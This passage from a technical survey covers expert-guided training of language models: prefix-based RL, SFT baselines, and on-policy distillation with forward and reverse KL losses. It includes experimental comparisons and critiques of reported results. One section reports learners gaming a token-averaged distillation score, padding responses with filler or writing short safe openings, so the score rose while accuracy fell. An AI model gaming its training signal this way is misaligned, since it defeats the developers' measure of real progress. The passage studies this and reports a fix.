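On the new hard problems, the adjusted prefixes score 12 points higher than PrefixRL. The computation excludes the initial measurements that set the prefix lengths, and some baselines were run only once. Beliaev describes the Prefix-RFT baseline only by its shrinking prefix, so the table may not show the effect of training on expert tokens. *MOER* (2026) also combines shrinking expert prefixes with the learner's own exploration.

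### Why SFT first can be weak or strong

SFT followed by reinforcement learning did poorly against PrefixRL but well in the corrected comparison with mixed methods. The amount and source of the data probably explain much of this difference. In the comparison with mixed methods, SFT used about 46,000 DeepSeek-R1 solutions to problems of mixed difficulty, and the model had not yet learned to reason at length. In the comparison with PrefixRL, SFT used 1,000 solutions, all to problems the model almost never solved, and in most experiments these came from the model's own rare successes. Such a small set is easy to memorise and contains little that the model couldn't already write.

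The Llama learner had also gone through large-scale SFT on a public collection of reasoning examples before the comparison began, so PrefixRL replaced only a second, much smaller round of SFT. Setlur and colleagues acknowledge that more SFT data would reduce the loss of entropy, but collecting it by repeated sampling on such hard problems takes a lot of compute.

Human solutions can be an even worse target for fine-tuning. When Qu and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on full human solutions to hard problems, the model solved 2.0 percent of them per attempt, compared with 13.6 percent after ordinary reinforcement learning and 15.5 percent with their guided method. Nobody has compared PrefixRL with SFT on tens of thousands of a stronger model's solutions to equally hard problems.

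### Wrong prefixes and prefixes beyond the learner

Masking stops the learner from copying a mistake in the prefix, but the learner still practises in states that the mistake created. A wrong prefix need not change the best policy if the learner can correct the error in those states and still solve the original problem normally. If it can't recover, every attempt fails and the prefix only wastes computation.

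Practising recovery from wrong prefixes can even improve a learner. In *DenoiseRL*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen learner prefixes from failed solutions by a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The learner averaged 42.2 over five benchmarks, compared with 39.6 for GRPO and 36.6 when the prefixes came from the small model's correct solutions. The learner could probably already solve most of the training problems, so correct prefixes took away useful practice. The method also lengthens the prefix when the learner succeeds too often, which makes a wrong prefix harder to recover from but a correct one easier to finish. If Xu and colleagues used the same rule for both, it put the correct prefixes at a disadvantage. *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR* (2026) also reports that prefixes from small models improved larger learners, especially when the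 learner could make many attempts at each problem.

Solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning are more troublesome. Collecting solutions by repeated sampling makes this error more likely on the hardest problems. If the model reasons correctly once in 10,000 attempts but reaches the answer by luck once in 1,000, about ten of every eleven collected solutions will be flawed. The verifier will accept the flawed solutions and reward the learner for completing the same bad arguments.

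A longer prefix may not help when the learner can't carry out the expert's method. Beliaev found that success fell in about 6 percent of the measured increases in prefix length, mostly when the prefix was long and unlike the learner's own writing. A very long prefix may also contain the answer, in which case the learner is rewarded for copying it.

PrefixRL also never directly teaches the learner to write the opening. A learner that would write that opening once in a million attempts can only become more likely to do so through back-generalisation. Qu and colleagues expect this to be insufficient when the learner lacks knowledge that the problem requires, and suggest that training may then need targets from the expert's solution.

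## Expert feedback on the learner's own outputs

Expert prefixes start the learner from a useful state, but it still receives only one reward at the end, shared by every token it wrote. In on-policy distillation, the learner writes the whole response and an expert model scores each token. This method applies DAgger to text, using the expert's probabilities instead of its corrective actions.

### The loop and its losses

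Training repeats four steps:

1. The learner samples a response to a prompt.
2. The expert reads the prompt and the response, and gives its next-token probabilities at every position. This takes one pass, because the text already exists.
3. The learner changes its weights to bring its own probabilities at those positions closer to the expert's.
4. The updated learner writes new responses.

With $s_t=(x,y_{<t})$ as the state, the forward-KL and reverse-KL losses are

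$$\mathcal{L}_F=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_E(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big],\qquad \mathcal{L}_R=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_E(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big].$$

Both use text that the learner wrote. Most versions treat that text as fixed when computing the gradient, so the gradient ignores how each token affects later states.

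Suppose the first token of an answer determines whether it follows method A, method B or a wrong solution. The learner has its usual probabilities. The expert now strongly prefers A but doesn't always choose it, because the reverse KL would be infinite if the expert gave zero probability to an option the learner sometimes chooses.

| First token leads to | Expert | Learner | $\log(\pi_E/\pi_\theta)$ |
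|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.90 | 0.01 | 4.50 |
| Method B | 0.09 | 0.20 | −0.80 |
| Wrong solution | 0.01 | 0.79 | −4.37 |

The forward KL is 3.93 and the reverse KL 3.57, but they push the learner towards A with very different force. A gradient step raises the learner's raw score for token $j$ in proportion to

$$\pi_E(j)-\pi_\theta(j)\ \text{ (forward)},\qquad \pi_\theta(j)\Big[\log\frac{\pi_E(j)}{\pi_\theta(j)}+D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_E)\Big]\ \text{ (reverse)}.$$

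For A, the forward push is 0.89 and the reverse push is 0.08. If the learner gave A a probability of one in a million, they would be 0.90 and about 0.00002. A gap in the learner's support therefore weakens the push from reverse KL much more than the push from forward KL.

Many implementations score only the token the learner sampled, using the log-ratio in the last column as the reward. The average reward is −3.57, which is minus the reverse KL, but the learner receives the +4.50 for A only once in a hundred samples.

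With unlimited training and enough capacity, either loss makes the learner a copy of the expert. Neither loss contains information about which answers are right. In the example, B's probability falls from 0.20 to 0.09 although B is correct, and the wrong solution keeps a probability of 0.01.

### From small T5 models to current practice

*On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) introduced the modern form of the method and called it generalised knowledge distillation. The learner's own outputs make up a fraction $\lambda$ of the training batches, and fixed outputs from the expert or a dataset make up the rest. The loss can use any divergence, including a family of Jensen–Shannon divergences that lie between forward and reverse KL.

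The expert was a T5 model with about 3 billion parameters, and the learners were T5 models with 77 million to 800 million. The learners had all been through SFT on the task first, because expert feedback is of little use if the learner's outputs are gibberish. Averaged over the learners, training purely on their own outputs improved them 2.1 times as much as the usual distillation methods did on summarisation, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on arithmetic problems. The best divergence depended on the task. Moving from forward towards reverse KL made the outputs less varied, but often better when the learner sampled at a temperature of 1.

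Interest grew in 2025 after the Qwen team reported results for an 8-billion-parameter model. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a post by an AI company, reproduces their figures:

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on expert outputs | 55.0 | 55.6 | not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

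On-policy distillation did better than reinforcement learning on both tests using a tenth of the GPU-hours. Those hours presumably exclude training the expert, which has to happen before distillation can begin.

Thinking Machines then ran a similar experiment. SFT on 400,000 prompts brought Qwen3-8B-Base to 60 percent on AIME 2024, and about 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised it to 70 percent. The company extrapolated that SFT alone would need about 2 million prompts to reach 70 percent. By this estimate, distillation took about one-ninth as much computation as SFT if the SFT data already existed, and about one-thirtieth if someone had to generate it. However, nobody ran the larger SFT. The two methods also used different experts, since the SFT data came from QwQ-32B and a Qwen3 model scored the learner's outputs.

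By 2026, several large developers had used the method to combine specialists into one model. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (Xie, Friedman et al., 2026) lists GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 among the models trained this way. Step 3.5 Flash and Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 were instead trained with SFT on the specialists' outputs.

### The expert judges text it would not have written

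On-policy distillation removes the covariate shift of behavior cloning, but it requires the expert to give feedback in the learner's states, some of which the expert would never have reached.

The expert scores each token by how likely it is given the preceding text, so a wrong token can still score well. In an example from Thinking Machines, a question asks how many ice cubes are left in a frying pan. The right answer is zero because they melt, but the learner treated the question as plain arithmetic and got it wrong. The expert, which answers the question correctly on its own, gave low scores to the tokens that started the learner on the wrong track. It did not penalise the final answer, because that answer was entirely predictable from what the learner had already written.

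Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here*, measured how well an expert model continues a learner's text as that text gets longer. A 1.5-billion-parameter model began solutions to AIME problems, and a 32-billion-parameter expert took over after different numbers of tokens. The longer the learner's opening, the less often the expert finished correctly. The expert's highest next-token probability also fell, but it stayed much higher when the expert continued its own text. Distillation didn't help, as the midpoint of the decline in a fitted curve came at 7,430 tokens before distillation and 7,040 after.

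An expert's advice can still be good when its accuracy falls. Some openings are hard for any model to recover from, and when the expert spreads its probability over several continuations, its uncertainty may be justified. But the learner's results also suffered with very long responses. When Liu and colleagues varied the maximum response length during training, its accuracy improved between 3,000 and 9,000 tokens, levelled off around 16,000 and fell clearly at 39,000.

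They argue that when the expert is unsure, the remaining signal reinforces the learner's existing habits. The reward formula seems to imply something else. If the expert in the table gave each of the three options a probability of one third, the log-ratio would be +3.5 for A and −0.86 for the wrong solution, which would push the learner to spread its probability out. That push is still unhelpful because it doesn't depend on which option is better.

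Among the learner's most likely next tokens, their remedy gives extra reward to those that leave the expert more confident about the token that follows. This raised a 7-billion-parameter learner's average over six maths and coding benchmarks by 2.57 points, and its score on AIME 2026 by 4.92 points with a limit of 39,000 tokens.

Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?*, controlled the mismatch in a small navigation task. They trained the expert to move towards one target and the learner towards another, and varied the angle between the targets from 30 to 90 degrees. They then distilled the learner in two ways. The token-level version rewards each action by its own log-ratio. The sequence-level version also adds the log-ratios of all later actions, which gives the correct gradient for the reverse KL between whole trajectories.

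At 30 and 45 degrees, both versions brought the learner to the expert's target. At 60 degrees and above, the learner strayed far from the expert's usual path, and the sequence-level version ran into trouble while the token-level version remained stable. Zhang and colleagues explain this by assuming that the noise in the expert's scores grows in proportion to the step number. If $\delta$ sets the size of the noise, the first action's total reward over $T$ steps has an error variance of

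$$\delta^2\sum_{k=1}^{T}k^2\approx\frac{\delta^2T^3}{3},$$

so doubling the length multiplies it by about eight. The token-level version avoids this by ignoring the consequences of each action, which is a bias worth accepting when the later scores are poor. Thinking Machines also found no benefit in counting later tokens.

Even when the expert gives feedback on each token, training on the late part of a response can leave the learner worse than when it started. Zhang and colleagues found this in maths experiments with a learner and an expert of 1.5 billion parameters each, training on only one tenth of each response at a time. The learner improved most when trained on the early and middle parts.

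Generating and distilling only the first 1,536 tokens of each response, a tenth of the full length, gave an average of 53.3 on three maths tests, compared with 54.8 for full responses, and cut training from 29.7 hours to 5.3. With a second pair of models, the short responses did slightly better, at 74.1 against 73.0. This probably works because an expert's way of reasoning shows early in a solution. But in a navigation task with an obstacle, where the later moves differ from the first ones, training on only the first fifth of each run gave a success rate of zero.

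### When a stronger expert teaches worse

An expert that is better at the task can produce a worse learner. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model with each of four experts. Two were the released Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and the other two were versions of those sizes that had also trained with GRPO. The GRPO-trained 4-billion-parameter model was the best of the four at maths but produced the worst learner, which stayed near 2 percent on AIME 2025 throughout training. The GRPO-trained 1.7-billion-parameter model produced the best learner.

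To explain this, they measure whether the expert prefers the learner's correct responses to its incorrect ones. If $\overline{\Delta\ell}$ is the average of $\log(\pi_E/\pi_\theta)$ over the tokens of a response, the informativeness of the expert is

$$\mathcal{I}=\mathbb{E}\big[\,\overline{\Delta\ell}\mid\text{correct}\,\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\,\overline{\Delta\ell}\mid\text{incorrect}\,\big].$$

Suppose an expert gives correct responses an average log-ratio of −0.3 per token and incorrect ones −0.2. Then $\mathcal{I}=-0.1$, and the learner gets a larger penalty for correct responses than for incorrect ones. This can happen if the learner's correct solutions are written in a way that the expert is unlikely to write.

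The strongest expert had a negative $\mathcal{I}$ throughout. The two released models had an $\mathcal{I}$ close to zero, and their learners improved quickly on easier problems and then stopped improving. The best expert's $\mathcal{I}$ started negative and became positive during training, shortly before the learner's late improvement.

The measure $\mathcal{I}$ is sensible, but Wang and colleagues overstate its accuracy when they write that it precisely predicts the outcome. They used only four experts, and $\mathcal{I}$ depends on the learner's current responses, so a change in $\mathcal{I}$ could just as well result from learning as cause it. $\mathcal{I}$ also doesn't explain why experts with a value near zero taught so well at first.

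They also found that learners could raise the expert's average score without solving more problems. If a wrong solution of 100 tokens has log-ratios that add up to −20, its average is −0.2. Adding 900 tokens of filler to which both models assign equal probability brings the average to −0.02. In one run, responses grew until they hit the length limit, while the average score rose and accuracy fell. In another, the learner ended up writing only a short, safe opening. A low reverse KL between complete responses always means that the behaviour is likely under the expert, which is why Thinking Machines calls reverse KL "unhackable", but this guarantee doesn't hold when the score is averaged over tokens. Limiting the size of each token's score removed both problems in these experiments.

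Distilled learners were clearly ahead of the original learner with a few dozen attempts per problem, but the gap had mostly closed by 1,024 attempts. For this learner, at least, the method mainly increased the frequency of solutions it could already produce. This is expected from the reverse-KL gradient, which barely changes the probability of tokens that the learner almost never writes. Thinking Machines recommends SFT first for the same reason, to give the learner some probability on the tokens it will need.

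One can also change the divergence where the expert is unsure. Jin, Min and colleagues report in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* that reverse KL reduces variety and gives unstable signals when the expert has high entropy, so they add forward KL at those positions.

### Well-tuned SFT catches up

The strongest evidence against the need for on-policy data comes from Xie and colleagues. They used reinforcement learning to train specialists from the same starting model, then taught a fresh copy of that model to do everything the specialists could. One set of specialists covered maths, following instructions and database queries. The other covered three multi-turn agent tasks: household chores in a text game, online shopping and database queries. The experiments used four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

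The comparison covered four methods. SFT copied the specialists' successful outputs, and soft-label distillation used forward KL to match the specialists' full probabilities on the same outputs. A hybrid method let the learner write its next response after a recorded specialist history. The fourth method was ordinary on-policy distillation with reverse KL. The learning rate was tuned separately for each method, and the choice of rate changed SFT's validation score by up to 11.3 points.

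The main measure was the share of the specialists' improvement that the learner recovered. Across the eight combinations of model and task set, the learner recovered 94.7 to 99.0 percent with SFT and 95.9 to 99.3 percent with on-policy distillation. Neither method was consistently better. On tasks outside the specialists' training, SFT lost an average of 3.6 points and on-policy distillation lost 2.5.

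On-policy distillation used far more compute than SFT. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it took 383 GPU-hours on the first set of tasks and 416 on the second, which is 14.8 and 23.1 times the 26 and 18 GPU-hours that SFT took. The SFT figures exclude the time the specialists needed to write the training data, about 14 and 45 GPU-hours. If we count all of that time toward a single SFT run, the ratios fall to 9.7 and 6.6.

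Xie and colleagues also reran four published comparisons that had favoured on-policy distillation over SFT. They tuned both methods and, for SFT, used only expert outputs that had passed a check.

| Study and task | Published: SFT / on-policy | Rerun: SFT / on-policy |
|---|---|---|
| Open-MOPD, several specialists | 25.7 / 31.2 | 32.1 / 32.6 |
| SKD, grade-school maths | 18.7 / 25.3 | 22.3 / 25.1 |
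| TCOD, household tasks | 28.8 / 63.1 | 75.2 / 78.0 |
| ReOPD, maths with a Python tool | 45.0 / 51.0 | 54.6 / 54.7 |

On-policy distillation stayed ahead in all four, but by 0.1 to 2.8 points instead of 5.5 to 34.3. Some of the original baselines had avoidable weaknesses. For example, the SKD code also trained SFT to predict the prompt, and it gave both methods the same learning rate. For TCOD, Xie and colleagues trained on every action in an episode, whereas the framework's default is to train on only the last message.

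The reruns have weaknesses too. In three of them, Xie and colleagues chose settings using the same benchmarks they report, and the new SFT data for Open-MOPD differed from the original in more than the filtering. Still, this is the second time in this literature that a large advantage over SFT has turned out to come mostly from a poor SFT baseline. The first was in work on mixed updates, where Limozin and colleagues found that software bugs had weakened the baseline.

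### Why low error on the expert's text can be enough

Xie and colleagues offer a short proof of why SFT can keep up. Let $L$ be the forward KL at each token, added up over a whole response and averaged over the expert's responses. By the chain rule for KL, $L$ equals the KL between the two models' distributions over complete responses. A standard inequality then limits the difference in how often they succeed:

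$$\big|\Pr\nolimits_{E}(\text{success})-\Pr\nolimits_{\theta}(\text{success})\big|\le\sqrt{L/2}.$$

If $L=0.02$, the learner's success rate is within 10 percentage points of the expert's. The learner's own actions determine which states it visits, but a learner this close to the expert seldom leaves the expert's path. The argument resembles the one Foster and colleagues used to remove the horizon from the bound for behavior cloning.

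The bound still depends on the length of the response, because $L$ sums the KL over all tokens. For 1,000 tokens, $L=0.02$ means an average KL of 0.00002 per token. At 0.001 per token, $L$ is 1 and the bound allows a difference of 71 points, so it is too loose to be useful. The same inequality holds for the reverse KL on the learner's own text, so the proof gives no reason to prefer either method. It only shows that expert text is enough if the learner can match the expert very closely. That is plausible in these experiments because every specialist started as a copy of the learner, so some setting of the learner's weights reproduces each specialist exactly.

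In theory, on-policy data should help more when the expert is too large for the learner to copy. Xie and colleagues tested this by using 8-billion-parameter specialists as experts for the 1.7-billion-parameter learner. Each cell below gives the percentage of the specialists' improvement that the learner recovered, followed by the learner's average change on other tasks.

| Method | Maths, instructions and databases | Three multi-turn tasks |
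|---|---|---|
| SFT | 92.5 / −9.2 | 99.3 / −14.8 |
| Soft-label distillation | 88.6 / −8.4 | 93.0 / −11.7 |
| Hybrid | 80.9 / −3.0 | 78.9 / −1.1 |
| On-policy distillation | 77.4 / −2.3 | 73.3 / −3.3 |

SFT taught the new tasks better than on-policy training did but damaged other skills much more, which fits the earlier evidence that on-policy training protects old skills. On-policy training's weaker results on the new tasks have at least two possible causes. Reverse KL gives little weight to tokens the learner rarely generates, and a larger expert's feedback may also be less useful on a small learner's text. An experiment with forward KL on the learner's own outputs would help separate these causes, but Xie and colleagues did not include one.

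These results don't necessarily contradict the savings that Thinking Machines reported. The Thinking Machines learner had already been through SFT on 400,000 prompts, and it improved slowly with more data of the same kind. Judging by the number and size of the updates, Xie and colleagues gave their learners roughly 12,000 prompts for the first set of tasks. On-policy distillation may be more useful after SFT than as a replacement for it. The experiments by Xie and colleagues also stop at 8 billion parameters, and the larger specialists came from the learner's own model family.

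### What the method requires

On-policy distillation needs the expert's probability for tokens that somebody else wrote, which rules out many commercial models as experts.

The two models also need compatible vocabularies. If the learner represents 177 as three tokens and the expert represents it as one, their probabilities don't line up position by position. Developers therefore usually choose an expert from the learner's model family or another that shares its vocabulary, which leaves them with far fewer options than SFT does.

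Finally, the learner has to keep generating new responses. In Xie and colleagues' runs, this took 86.5 to 96.0 percent of the time in each training step, while the expert's scoring took at most 2.6 percent. When the learner acts over several turns, it also needs an environment that responds to its actions.

Training repeatedly on one stored set of the learner's outputs and the expert's scores saves time, but the data becomes off-policy as the learner changes. *Rethinking Offline On-Policy Distillation*, by Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), reports that an existing version of this method, Lightning OPD, improved a 4-billion-parameter learner in maths but failed on questions that required several web-style searches. On those questions, the learner's average score fell from 45.2 after supervised fine-tuning to 42.1, while ordinary on-policy distillation raised it to 48.4. The mismatch was larger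 in the search task, where the expert gave a token at least a third less probability than the learner did at 27 percent of positions, compared with 13 percent in maths.

Storing only one number per position was part of the problem. If the learner gives the recorded token a probability of 0.79 and the expert gives it 0.50, the stored score pushes the learner to lower its probability but doesn't specify which tokens should receive the other 0.29. The learner can satisfy every such score by flattening its whole distribution, and its entropy did rise sharply. Fresh sampling avoids this in the long run, because any token that gains too much probability will eventually be sampled and get a low score. Sun and colleagues instead stored both models' probabilities for several likely tokens at selected positions. This raised the evaluation score to 49.5 using 13.8 GPU-hours, compared with 146 for ordinary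 on-policy distillation.

### Mixed designs and experts with extra information

Some methods let the expert edit the learner's text as well as score it. In *Reasoning Compression with Mixed-Policy Distillation*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a 1.7-billion-parameter learner write a solution and an 8-billion-parameter expert shorten it without adding ideas. The learner was then trained to match the expert's probabilities on the shortened version. Its answers became up to 27.1 percent shorter, and its accuracy generally held or improved. The shortened text follows the learner's reasoning but is no longer on-policy, because the expert wrote it.

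In self-distillation, the expert is the learner itself with extra information in its prompt, such as a worked solution. This removes the need for a larger model and guarantees that the expert and learner share a vocabulary. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) lists Cursor's Composer 2.5 as one product that uses it. The drawback is an imitation gap, because the learner has to act without the extra information that the expert used.

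Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn of another danger in *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient*, which is that a model that has seen the solution may still give high scores to individually reasonable tokens in a wrong answer. They therefore combine self-distillation with a verifier reward and apply the expert's feedback only to responses that score above their group's average. They also reduce the weight of this feedback towards the end of training.

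This filter makes the advice safer but discards much of the potential benefit of the extra information. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, giving a model the solution helped almost only on attempts that had originally failed, which the filter excludes.
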